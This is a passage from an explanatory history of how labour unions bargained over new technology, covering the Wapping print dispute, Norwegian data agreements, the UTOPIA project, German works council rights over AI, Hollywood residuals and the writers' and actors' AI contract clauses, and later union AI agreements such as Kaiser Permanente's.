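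SOGAT also had members at the three big newspaper wholesalers and told them not to handle Murdoch's titles. This was secondary action, or industrial action by people who work for another employer, which Acts of 1980 and 1982 had made unlawful. On 10 February the High Court fined SOGAT £25,000 and seized all its assets. The union could not pay its bills or even use its officers' cars. In May its executive voted 22 to 11 to withdraw the instruction, and the union got its assets back two days later.

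Murdoch was under pressure too, with sales and advertising revenue falling. He offered redundancy pay, a chance to apply for work at Wapping and the gift of an old printing works, but on union recognition he promised only a review in a year. SOGAT's members voted the offer down by 2,081 to 1,415, then rejected a slightly better one by 2,372 to 960. At a History & Policy (2011) seminar, one speaker argued that Murdoch was in no hurry because he wanted to see the unions publicly beaten. That account fits the later months better than the spring and summer, when he made both offers and some of his directors still thought they could lose.

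The unions ran out of money first. SOGAT asked its members for 58 pence a week, but they voted against it by 51,187 to 44,265. When News International went back to court over the picketing, SOGAT's executive ended the strike on 5 February 1987 without holding a ballot or telling the NGA, which gave up the following day. The strikers received the compensation from the last offer but did not get their jobs back, and the company stopped recognising both unions.

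### Why the endings differed

An employer that can publish during a strike has a better fallback, which can wipe out the gain from a deal. The worker in the earlier example produces 160 a day with the new machine, has a fallback of 40 and earns 100. If the employer can use substitutes and still clear 100 a day for each striker, the surplus shrinks from 120 to 160 − 40 − 100 = 20, and pay drops to 50. If the employer can clear 120, there is no surplus left and no reason to sign a deal. The New York printers agreed to a deal when the Times's fallback had improved but still left a surplus to share. Murdoch's fallback left little or no surplus even before the London strike began.

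Blissett disagrees with the many historians who conclude that the London unions could not have won whatever they did, and the evidence on timing supports him. In the autumn of 1985 Murdoch had borrowed heavily to buy the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, and he was not ready to produce his papers without the printers. Managers told Blissett that a strike then would have forced them to move existing staff to Wapping and recognise the unions there. They were speaking years later, when admitting this could no longer hurt them, but Murdoch's biographer and one of his editors also describe how vulnerable he was. Blissett expects that even a strike that autumn would have ended in large job losses, with negotiated severance pay. It would probably have won something closer to the New York deal, but it would not have saved the trade.

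The law made such a strike hard to organise. Under the 1982 Act a union had to disown unofficial action publicly or risk heavy damages, so SOGAT's general secretary, Brenda Dean, could not openly encourage a walkout. Her allies say she expected one, while the workplace leaders say they heard she was against it. Dean and these leaders disliked each other so much that neither side asked the other. Blissett thinks personal hatreds, including this one and another between Dean and the NGA's leader, did a great deal to lose the dispute. He may overstate their importance because he built his study around them, but SOGAT's boycott did work in Liverpool and Glasgow, where local officers got on well with the London strikers.

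The New York unions were more united than the London ones, and the electricians show this most clearly. In New York in 1963, their leader helped hold ten unions together for a strike that was mainly about other people's work. In London, their union helped staff the plant that replaced the printers. Strike levies also had more support in the American union, where 74% of typographers agreed to one for the New York strikers. In SOGAT, 54% of voters refused one for their own strikers.

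Most of Britain's other national papers soon stopped recognising the print unions as well, and cut thousands of jobs. But producing a newspaper without its unions did not always make it profitable. When ten of the Daily News's eleven unions stopped work in October 1990, the paper kept coming out, but its circulation fell by 70% and its advertising revenue fell to 11% of the previous year's level. It lost $800,000 a day for five months. Its owner, the Tribune Company, then paid Robert Maxwell, a British publisher, about $60 million to take it over.

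## Technology agreements and works councils in Scandinavia and Germany

New York's printers could veto a typesetting computer but had no part in designing one. In the 1970s, unions in Norway and Sweden sought a role in design and won technology agreements, which are collective agreements on how an employer introduces or uses a new technology. German law instead gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them at a workplace, the right to delay some systems until the employer and the council agree on how to use them.

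### What the Norwegian metalworkers studied

At the end of the 1960s, many local branches of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked their head office about numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions. The head office was as unsure as the branches about how the machines would affect members' work. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula, suggested that the union apply for public research money and build knowledge "at least equal" to the employers'.

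The engineering employers' association tried to move the project from Nygaard's institute to a technical university whose researchers it found less radical, but the union refused, and work began in January 1971 (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009, *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*). Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major Norwegian research project that a union ran without employers taking part.

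The researchers started by writing reports on the planning and control systems that engineering firms were about to install. Nygaard soon worried that shop stewards would leave these on the shelf, so in the autumn of 1971 the project changed its definition of a result. A report now counted only if it led the union or one of its branches to act. The team wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing, and from the summer of 1972 the branches at four plants used it to study their own workplaces:

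- At Hydraulikk in Brattvåg, the branch drew up an action programme on company policy.
- At Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker, it evaluated a new control system.
- At NEBB, an electrical engineering firm in Oslo, it looked at organisation, control systems and working conditions.
- At the Øglænd bicycle factory in Sandnes, it assessed the planning of a new production building, among other things.

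About 120 people had helped write the project's eight reports by the time it ended in spring 1973.

### The 1975 data agreement

In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and its union branch asked Nygaard to help in the talks. Elgsaas and Hegna call the outcome the world's first data agreement. It gave employees a right to information and a part in designing, introducing and using the company's data systems. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a framework agreement on similar lines.

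Workers could also elect "data shop stewards", in addition to their ordinary ones, to deal with computer systems. The unions wanted someone on their side who knew enough to judge how a system would affect working conditions. Workers had long complained that the experts their employers brought in could not talk to them or understand their problems. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then extended the main rights to every enterprise in Norway. Employers had to keep workers informed about planning and control systems, train them to understand the systems and let them help design them.

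None of this gave workers a share of the savings or a guaranteed job. When Nygaard spoke in New Zealand in 1980, he listed the agreements' main provisions as information, retraining and a role in systems development, according to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*. That year, a Labour Party committee that included him warned that computers could cause considerable unemployment in the short run unless the government and the unions acted. Its members evidently did not expect the data agreements to protect jobs on their own.

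Elgsaas and Hegna say that computers came into Norwegian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, and give much of the credit to the unions' involvement and the 1977 Act. They may be right, but Elgsaas had sat on the project's steering committee, and they do not compare Norway with a country that lacked such rules. Conflict can also be rare because few people are losing their jobs.

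### Sweden and the UTOPIA project

Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 required employers to negotiate with the union before making an important change, although they could go ahead if the talks failed. Parliament also decided that year to set up a Center for Working Life, where researchers worked with unions, using money from a wage tax that all employers paid. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, traces how this led the unions to design computers themselves.

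Early projects with local unions found that suppliers had settled so much about a system before it reached a workplace that the union had little left to negotiate. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, tried to get around this by developing the technology from the workers' side. It worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, and the unions behind it represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers, though only about fifteen people took part directly.

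In a project on text and image processing for newspapers, graphic workers and computer scientists worked side by side at a laboratory in Stockholm, trying out ways of laying out pages on mock-ups of screens and tools. In 1983 the project published requirement specifications to guide workers on what to demand of new equipment, and unions used them in their negotiations. The project also cooperated with Liber, a state-owned company developing a page-processing system. According to Bauhaus Dessau, its newspaper sites were *Aftonbladet* in Sweden and *Information* in Denmark.

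In New York, the new computer jobs had gone to people outside the printers' union. UTOPIA's designers wanted tools that made good use of printers' skills, so that publishers would still need printers after the change. The design of the tools would have reserved the new jobs for existing workers, a goal other unions pursued through contract clauses.

The researchers hoped to start a "new Scandinavian model" of technology development, and later blamed its failure on a lack of cooperation between unions. Lundin points to the unusual setting, which included state funding, a state-owned supplier, a Social Democratic newspaper and a staff-owned newspaper. An ordinary commercial publisher had much less reason to pay for tools that would keep it dependent on skilled printers.

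The practice of involving users in design did spread, and a company can adopt it without a union, but designers often skip it. In *Co-operative Design*, a twenty-year retrospective, Sjögren and Sundblad attribute this mostly to lack of time and insight, and rarely to ill will.

Lundin also cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than graphic workers in Britain and America. UTOPIA can hardly explain this, since it worked with only two newspapers. He is less convincing when he calls the British and American unions' strategy broadly Luddite, since New York's printers had accepted full automation in 1974 in return for lifetime jobs.

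### When a German works council can say no

A German works council is legally separate from a union and may not call a strike. But under the Works Constitution Act, which juris publishes in English, an employer needs the council's consent on certain subjects, including the introduction of equipment "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance.

The courts have read those words very broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), a law firm's note, the Federal Labour Court considers it enough that a device is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Since most workplace software records who did what and when, the rule covers most of it, including programs bought for other purposes.

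An employer that wants to introduce an AI system therefore has to go through several steps:

1. While still planning, it tells the council about the system, hands over the documents and discusses the likely effects on people's work. It must do this early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan.
2. The council may call in an outside expert to assess the system.
3. If the system can monitor employees, the two sides must agree on its use before it goes live.
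4. If they cannot agree, either side can take the matter to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair who votes only to break a tie. Its decision binds both sides, and the employer pays its costs.
5. If the employer switches the system on without an agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 made it easier for works councils to bring in experts on AI. A council normally has to show that it needs an expert, but the law now assumes the need whenever the council has to assess AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, explains that an employer can no longer object that the council already knows enough or that the company has its own experts. The two sides must still agree on the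 expert, the amount of work and the cost. If they don't, the council has to go to court.

The 2021 Act also stated that the employer's duty to inform the council about planned working methods includes AI. It confirmed that guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals still need the council's consent when employers use AI to help draft them.

### Investment, jobs and pay

The council's rights over monitoring are much stronger than its rights over whether the employer buys a machine or cuts staff.

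| Subject | What the council can demand | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can monitor employees | Consent before use | The committee decides |
| Retraining when a change makes people's skills inadequate | A joint decision | The committee decides |
| Bonus rates and methods of calculating pay | Consent | The committee decides |
| Investment and rationalisation plans | Information and discussion | The employer decides |
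| Staffing levels | Information, discussion and a reply to its proposals | The employer decides |
| A major reorganisation | Negotiation over whether and how to do it | The employer decides |
| Compensation for that reorganisation | A "social plan" | The committee decides |
| An individual dismissal | A hearing and, on some grounds, an objection | The employer can dismiss |

The social plan has the most direct effect on workers' incomes, because it compensates them for lost pay, benefits and pensions. But an employer that only cuts staff owes a plan only above a certain number of dismissals. In a workplace of 1,000 people the threshold is 10%, so the council could not force a plan for 80 dismissals. The threshold does not apply if the AI system amounts to an entirely new way of working, so the council would have a stronger case if it could show this. People who retire or leave voluntarily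 don't count toward the threshold, so an employer that relies on attrition can avoid a plan. The committee must also keep the plan's cost low enough not to endanger the company or its remaining jobs.

A works council can at least delay a dismissal by objecting to it, for example on the grounds that the employee could do another job after reasonable retraining. An employee who then sues can usually keep working until the final judgment, which postpones the employer's savings.

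A German works council cannot negotiate pay that unions and employers normally set by collective agreement, although it has a say over bonuses and pay methods. It can therefore influence how an employer uses AI without securing workers any of the profit.

Under the bargaining rule, a council that could block a new machine indefinitely while its members drew their normal pay might win as large a raise as the threat of a strike would. In the example from the first section, the old method pays the worker 70 and leaves the employer 30, and the new machine raises output to 160. The surplus from a deal would be 160 − 70 − 30 = 60, and an equal split would raise pay to 70 + 30 = 100, without anyone having to go without wages. In practice, the committee can end the delay, and the council cannot ask for wages in return for its signature.

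A works council can still offer an employer speed in exchange for influence. Gehrmann and colleagues say employers want general agreements on AI so that they can introduce new systems faster, while councils want to enforce their rights and have a say. Neither side can force such an agreement on the other.

### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

The first German ruling on works councils and ChatGPT went against the council. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global medical technology company let its employees use ChatGPT and similar tools through private accounts at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court to forbid the use of AI and order the company to remove the guidelines.

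The court refused the council's request in January 2024. According to Baker Tilly, an advisory firm, the council had relied on its rights over employees' conduct, monitoring and health. The court saw the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer can give without the council's consent. The right over monitoring did not apply either, because the employer could not see what people did in their private accounts.

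The ruling is narrow. The court decided it in summary proceedings, and Gehrmann and colleagues expect that companies will usually need the council's consent to install their own AI system or add AI to existing software. An employer could avoid needing consent by leaving employees on private accounts, but it would then have little control over what company data they typed in.

In December 2024, a regional court in Hesse also limited works councils' right over monitoring, holding that it does not extend to data protection. Councils often want an agreement to specify where the employer stores personal data and when it deletes them. Under the ruling, they can ask for such terms but cannot insist on them.

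### Can early consultation change the decision?

Critics say that consultation legitimises what management has already decided, because employee representatives who spend months on the details and then sign find it hard to object to the result. UTOPIA's founders had made a similar complaint about negotiating over finished systems. The same criticism can also be made of the German rules. A works council might win strict limits on the use of login records in a system that eliminates half a department, because the employer needs its consent on the records but only has to discuss the job cuts with it.

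Defenders reply that a council which hears of a system early can get it changed while it is still easy to change. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), a model agreement from a research centre in Bochum, argues for early information and joint introduction. UTOPIA showed that workers could help design a workable alternative. Commercial employers that chose a different system because of what their workers said are harder to find, and Norway's record shows more clearly what rights workers had than what they changed. Statistical studies of works councils offer a better test. The defenders' argument is more persuasive where the employer needs the council's consent, since ignoring the council at the planning stage risks a long delay later.

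Employers complain about this delay. The law firm Luther writes that some councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a template from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, would let a company introduce an AI system provisionally while negotiations continue. A council that signed it would give up much of its leverage, because the employer would no longer lose anything by waiting.

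Germany's works council rules may soon change. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) reports that the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects employers and unions to propose how. In September 2026, employers called for narrower and quicker works council participation in some cases, to give companies more freedom in crises and restructuring, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall answered that councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). By December, the national employer and union federations had agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy, but they could not agree on the role of co-determination, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen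 sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

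## Hollywood's payments for reuse and the writers' AI rules

A German works council can delay new software but cannot claim a share of the savings. American musicians, actors and screenwriters have won such shares since the 1940s, through royalties on records and residuals, which are payments for each reuse of a performance or script. In 2023 the screenwriters added rules that stop a studio from using an AI draft to cut a writer's minimum pay or take away credit.

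### Leverage over new work and old copies

A recording can replace the people who made it. A dance hall with a jukebox doesn't need a band, and a television channel showing an old film doesn't need actors that evening. American law gave musicians no way to charge for this, because the Copyright Act of 1909 gave rights over mechanical copies of music to composers but not to the musicians who played it (Music Performance Trust Fund, 2022).

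Musicians could still refuse to make new records, but the company can go on selling the ones it already has. Suppose the worker from the first section, who produces 100 a day and has a fallback of 40, is a recording musician. If the company can earn 60 a day during a strike by reissuing old records, the surplus is 100 − 40 − 60 = 0, and the company has no reason to offer a deal. Once the public tires of the old records and they bring in only 20 a day, the surplus is 40 and pay is 60. A recording strike therefore works slowly, and the strikers need something else to live on.

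### The recording ban of 1942

James Caesar Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), stopped all commercial recording on 1 August 1942. According to Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, the union controlled almost every professional musician in the country. Most professionals earned the larger part of their living from live work in unionised venues, so they still had an income during the ban, and anyone the union expelled for recording would lose far more than a recording fee.

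The companies had expected the ban and stockpiled recordings. They also brought in records from Mexico and Cuba, and had singers imitate instruments until Petrillo warned the leading vocalists to stop. The war had cut off most of the shellac needed to press discs, so the companies could not have made many more records anyway.

In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban in return for a fee on each record, which would go into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies objected to paying to benefit people they had never employed. Decca gave in that September and most of the others followed, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out. The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply in October, but Petrillo refused to give the last companies better terms than the rest had accepted. Roosevelt had already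 said he would not seize the industry, because the ban was not unduly hindering the war effort.

Competition ended the musicians' strike after the president had failed to. The government had raised the shellac quotas, Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor so that he could record for Decca. Columbia and RCA Victor signed in November 1944, more than 27 months after the strike began.

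According to Leiter, the fee ran from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or from 0.7% to 2.5% of the price. The Music Performance Trust Fund describes a flat 2.5% of sales, but Leiter was writing only a few years later and gives the whole scale. The fund had taken in about $4.5 million by the end of 1947. The union spent it on nearly 19,000 free performances at veterans' hospitals, schools and other places, which created more than 450,000 single engagements at roughly $10 each. It divided the money among its locals by membership, and most received $10.43 a member, whether or not records had put anyone there out of work.

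Petrillo justified the fund by arguing that "canned music" had destroyed musicians' jobs. A War Labor Board panel disagreed. Time's *Labor Offbeat* reported that the panel found no important unemployment among musicians and noted that two-thirds of the union's members did not depend on music for a living. But the panel was looking during a war, when unemployment tends to be low. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM radio stations employed musicians steadily all year, though Leiter cannot say how many would have done so without records.

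The settlement did not slow the spread of recorded music. Radio stations paid no more for records than before, and the union gained no direct control over jukeboxes. The union had also tried to protect jobs more directly by assigning radio stations quotas of musicians, but the quotas did not last as long as the royalty. Congress curbed that kind of pressure in the Lea Act of 1946, the union stopped pressuring the networks' affiliates in 1948, and the number of staff musicians in radio fell substantially.

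### Taft-Hartley and the musicians who made the records

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made Petrillo's fund illegal in its original form. The act let an employer pay into a welfare fund only if employers and the union had an equal say in running it and the money went to the paying employers' own workers and their families. Petrillo's union ran its fund alone and hired musicians who had never made a recording.

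When the contracts expired at the end of 1947, Petrillo banned recording again. The big companies had stockpiled so many master recordings that Leiter thinks they would have lost money if the ban had ended at once. The two sides settled in December 1948 with a legal workaround that kept the royalty but took the money out of the union's control. The companies would pay similar royalties to an independent trustee, who would spend them on free public concerts and could hire union or non-union musicians. The companies chose the first trustee, and the Secretary of Labor would choose later ones. Because the fund now officially served the public, the rule about employees no longer seemed to apply, and the government's lawyers approved the plan.

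The musicians who played on the records still received none of the royalties. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner calls Petrillo their enemy. They had been on strike for about a third of the 1940s, and the royalties they won went mostly to part-timers in small towns. According to a 1956 magazine article, the fund divided $2.08 million among 179,000 people the previous year, an average of $11.60 each.

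Burlingame (1997) reports in *For the Record* that Petrillo also diverted to the fund a 10% raise for recording musicians in 1954 and, from 1955, the $25 that each of them had received when a studio sold a film to television. Under a 1951 agreement, a television producer who wanted union musicians also had to give the fund 5% of the show's budget, or $2,500 on a $50,000 programme. Most producers bought music recorded abroad instead, and by 1955 four-fifths of filmed television shows used it.

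That charge was badly designed because it fell on producers who hired union musicians and spared those who didn't. By contrast, employers owed the dockworkers' container royalty on containers that outsiders had packed.

Burlingame and Berliner both take the side of the recording musicians, whose association published Burlingame's book and had Berliner as an officer. Leiter, who had no tie to the association, thought the union's leaders sincerely wanted to create work. Even so, the $11.60 a year came at the recording musicians' expense and could not make up for a lost job.

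They rebelled in 1956 under Cecil Read, a Los Angeles trumpeter. Two years later their breakaway union won the right to bargain for television musicians and exchanged the 5% charge for a guarantee of at least one recording session per 13 episodes. The AFM won the rebels back in 1961 by promising half of the fund's royalties to the musicians who had played on the records.

### Residuals for actors and writers

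Actors and screenwriters sought payments to the individuals whose work was reused. By the mid-1950s actors received residuals for television reruns, but they received nothing when the big studios licensed cinema films to television. According to the actors' union, now called SAG-AFTRA, 83% of voting members backed a strike in March 1960.

The compromise gave actors residuals on films made from 1960 onward. They gave up their claim to older films in return for $2.25 million. LAist's *How the SAG Strike of 1960 Foreshadowed Hollywood's Current Battle* quotes a history that puts the payment at $2.5 million and says it went towards pensions and health care. The cutoff makes sense in bargaining terms, because the studios needed actors to make new films but could license the old ones without them.

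The screenwriters struck for 22 weeks in the same year. WGA East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains* records that they won 1.2% of the fee when a studio licensed a film to television ($1,200 on a $100,000 fee), 4% for television reruns, and a pension plan.

Residuals go to credited writers, and the sums are now much larger. For an hour-long drama on one of the biggest streaming services, they come to about $89,000 over three years. A writer who lost the credit because a studio counted a chatbot's draft as the original work would also lose that income.

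### The writers' AI rules of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions, struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023). The dispute covered pay, streaming residuals, staffing and AI. The studios were at first unwilling to negotiate over AI, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The contract of 25 September 2023 has a new Article 72 on generative AI (WGA, 2023).

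| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| A | Generative AI means software that learns patterns from data and produces content. Older tools, such as those for visual effects, fall outside the definition. |
| B | AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. |
| C | A company that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose this. The text cannot reduce the writer's pay, credit or further rights in the work. |
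| D | A writer needs the company's consent to use generative AI and must follow its policies. |
| E | A company cannot require a writer to use AI to write. It can require other tools, such as a plagiarism checker. |
| F | Both sides keep their legal claims on matters the article doesn't settle, including AI training. |
| G | Each company meets the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI. |

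Clause C matters most for pay. Writers get less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so a studio could otherwise have generated a bad screenplay and hired someone cheaply to "rewrite" it. One of the contract's own examples deals with this case:

1. A company gives Writer A a complete AI screenplay and asks for a rewrite.
2. It must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus a supplement for writing without assigned material.
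3. The AI draft does not count as source material, as a novel would, so it takes nothing away from Writer A's credit.
4. If the company then hires Writer B to revise the result, Writer B gets at least the rewrite minimum, and Writer A's script counts when the credits are decided.

In a second example, a writer turns an AI-generated story into a television script and earns the minimum for both story and script. In both examples, the company owes the same minimum as it would without the AI draft. Pay above the minimum has no such protection, and a studio that already has a passable draft might offer an established writer less.

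Writers who use AI with the company's consent keep full pay and credit for the result. A writer paid by the script can therefore benefit from working faster, but a television writer paid by the week may get fewer weeks of work.

Clause C applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might try to get around it by releasing an AI story as an e-book and then treating the book as source material. The contract forbids publishing for that purpose, but the guild would have to prove the studio's purpose.

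Studios can still use AI in development, as Vice reported in *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*. They can generate plots, outlines or whole scripts before hiring anyone. Article 72 also doesn't require them to employ any particular number of people. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, studios were already giving more work to fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared. The contract addresses that problem separately by setting minimum staffing for writers' rooms, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) called a hard-fought victory. Those minimums apply only once a company has decided to make a show.

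The contract's wording suggests that the guild only reserved the right to object to the use of scripts to train AI and did not ban it, a question Vice had raised. Clause F describes the law as "uncertain and rapidly developing" and leaves the guild, and writers who have kept certain rights in their work, free to argue that training infringes those rights.

The studios had refused to bargain over AI, but the strike clearly led them to sign seven clauses on it. They probably gave up little at the time, however, because in 2023 no chatbot could write a screenplay worth filming.

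### The 2026 contract

The writers reached their next contract without a strike. WGA (2026) reports that 4,282 members (90.38%) voted for it and 456 against. The contract runs for four years, to 1 May 2030.

Health insurance was at the centre of the contract. According to the WGA's summary, the health fund was strained by rising medical costs and a shrinking industry, because with fewer jobs, more writers were relying on coverage they had earned earlier. Companies now pay 16.25% of a writer's covered earnings into the fund, up from 13%, and will pay 16.75% from May 2027. The contract also raises the caps on the earnings that count. The guild expects at least $321 million in extra contributions over the four years, $280 million of it new money from the companies and the rest from the parental leave fund.

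Writers are paying for part of the health plan's rescue. Their premiums and other medical costs go up in 2027, and they will have to earn $53,773 to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759 (set in July 2025). Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three. Under the 2023 contract, these rates rose by 5%, 4% and 3.5%.

All the AI protections from 2023 remain, with one addition on training. Under the text that WGA (2026) publishes, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work for AI training and the licence meets all of these conditions:

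- The licence goes to an outside firm that is not affiliated with the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The guild can then ask for a confidential meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". It cannot veto the licence, and writers have no right to be paid. The contract sets no deadline for the notice, so the company could give it after signing the licence. A studio that trains its own model, or licenses scripts for a private tool, does not have to give notice under this clause.

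Press reports described the change differently. Before the text was public, NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) said the contract was expected to contain new rules on AI, "such as licensing for AI training", which could easily suggest that writers would be paid. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* was more accurate in saying that licensing scripts would become slightly more onerous.

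The guild's summary extends the notice to licences for finished films and shows based on writers' scripts, but the contract clause mentions only "literary material". The guild says the contract prevails wherever the two differ, so an arbitrator may have to decide whether licensing a finished episode also licenses its script.

The result resembles the actors' deal of 1960. The writers' guild did best where studios still needed writers, and got only notice and a meeting over scripts the studios already had. It might have won more by striking, but its members needed to rescue their failing health fund, and nine in ten voters accepted the terms. Notice does have some value, because if the guild learns what AI companies pay for scripts, it will know how much to ask for in 2030.

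The guild is also pressing its case on AI training elsewhere. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page for members updated in November 2026, lists a letter urging seven studio heads to stop what the guild calls AI theft of writers' work. WGA West has also joined briefs supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Writers would not automatically be paid if copyright owners won in court, because studios own the copyright in most scripts.

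### Actors and their digital replicas

AI can copy an actor's face or voice as well as the work. After their own strike in 2023, actors won rules on digital replicas, computer-generated versions of a performer. A producer needs the actor's consent and must describe the intended use. If the producer makes the replica with the actor's participation and uses it in new scenes, the producer pays the actor for the days those scenes would have taken to shoot. If the producer builds the replica from existing footage, the two sides negotiate a price.

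The first pay rule works much like the writers' clause C. If a replica stands in for three days of acting, the producer pays the actor for three days, and so saves on the shoot but not on the actor's wages. SAG-AFTRA (2023) reports that 78.33% of voters approved the contract, on a turnout of 38.15%. In 2025 the union also won detailed consent and pay rules for its commercials contracts, while journalists, nurses and teachers were bargaining for AI clauses.

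Video game performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. A game company can use recordings of an actor's voice to generate lines the actor never spoke, and could keep doing so during a strike. The settlement requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new material while they are on strike, which makes it harder for companies to continue production without them.

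Consent cannot protect actors from a "synthetic performer", a character made entirely with AI that does not copy any particular person, because nobody has a likeness to withhold. The actors' 2026 contract, a four-year deal that 91.4% of voters approved according to Screen Daily, tries to address this in a memorandum. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers declare that they do not intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless doing so would bring "significant additional value" to the film.

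The union argues that this test, together with an arbitration clause, will limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, according to RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve Four-Year Deal With AI Terms and Pension Merger* (2026). That may be optimistic, because a declaration of intent is weaker than a ban, and much depends on whether an arbitrator would accept lower cost as added value. The value has to be to the film, so the union can reasonably argue that savings alone would not be enough.

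### Enforcement and jobs

There is little public evidence on how well the writers' rules work. On its AI page, the guild asks members to report any AI material they receive and tells them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, since a transcript would give the company free written material. The guild's list of its actions on AI contains letters, court briefs and submissions to governments, but no arbitration under Article 72.

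Studios may be complying, or violations may be going unnoticed. A writer who receives an AI draft without being told can't easily identify it. A writer who suspects it must decide whether to complain about a company that might offer the next job. The twice-yearly meetings help only if companies answer candidly, and the guild may have to keep the answers confidential.

The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. AI is unlikely to explain much of that drop. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the writers' and actors' strikes halted most production for much of 2023. Streaming services had also begun ordering fewer shows after years of rapid growth. When the guild presented the 2026 contract, it blamed the job losses on "industry contraction".

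The AI rules set terms for each script but cannot make a studio order more scripts, so the lost jobs don't show that the rules failed. A clearer sign of AI's effect would be fewer writers, or fewer weeks of work, per episode on the shows studios still make. Article 72 does little to prevent such cuts, so writers would have to rely on the staffing minimums.

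## AI clauses in other union contracts since 2023

The Hollywood writers' rules protect a writer's minimum pay when a studio uses AI. Most other unions with AI clauses have instead won procedural rights, such as advance notice of a new system or a seat on a committee that discusses it. A few have won limits on layoffs. Clauses that give workers a share of the savings from AI are very hard to find.

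### From notice to a share of the savings

*Negotiating Tech* (Kresge 2025), a searchable inventory from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, collects technology clauses from more than 175 of the over 500 agreements reviewed. That proportion, about a third, doesn't measure how common AI clauses are, because the inventory gathers examples rather than sampling contracts at random and includes long-standing rules about other technologies.

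In Technically's *Automation meets arbitration*, Kresge says that AI clauses now often focus on process, and that workers want notice before a system is introduced and information about how it works. Equitable Growth (2026), an American think tank, notes that unions representing public employees, nurses and professional athletes are among those negotiating over such technology.

A toolkit from the American teachers' union for its members (AFT, 2026) quotes AI clauses from seven recent college and university agreements. Four provide for notice, discussion or a committee. One lets library and museum staff decide when AI is appropriate in their work, and requires their written consent before the employer copies their voice or likeness. Another reserves teaching for human instructors, and the last bars some layoffs. None gives staff any of the money AI saves. The union picked these as "wins",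 so the average contract is probably weaker.

| Kind of clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Brown University must tell its postdocs' union about AI policies that affect working conditions, and discuss them | Go ahead with the policy |
| Consultation | A faculty committee at Heartland reviews proposed AI tools and can ask to see the vendor's contract | Reject the committee's advice |
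| Human review | The University of Toronto recognises a need for human judgement in reviewing employment decisions | Let software make the first recommendation |
| Ban on layoffs | Eastern Illinois University may not lay off union staff as a "direct result" of generative AI | Leave jobs empty when people go |
| Share of savings | None of the seven; the dockworkers' container royalty is an older model | Keep everything above the agreed share |

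### How Kaiser and its unions reached a deal

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit American health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. Kaiser and the Alliance's AI agreement of August 2025 is unusually well documented because researchers from MIT sat in on the talks. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached it.

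1. In autumn 2024 Kochan presented ideas for involving workers in AI decisions, first to the unions' leaders and then to a joint committee with management.
2. In February 2025 about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference before bargaining began.
3. From May to August, 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times, for two or three days each. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs before anyone proposes terms.
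4. On 22 August the main bargaining committee approved their text.

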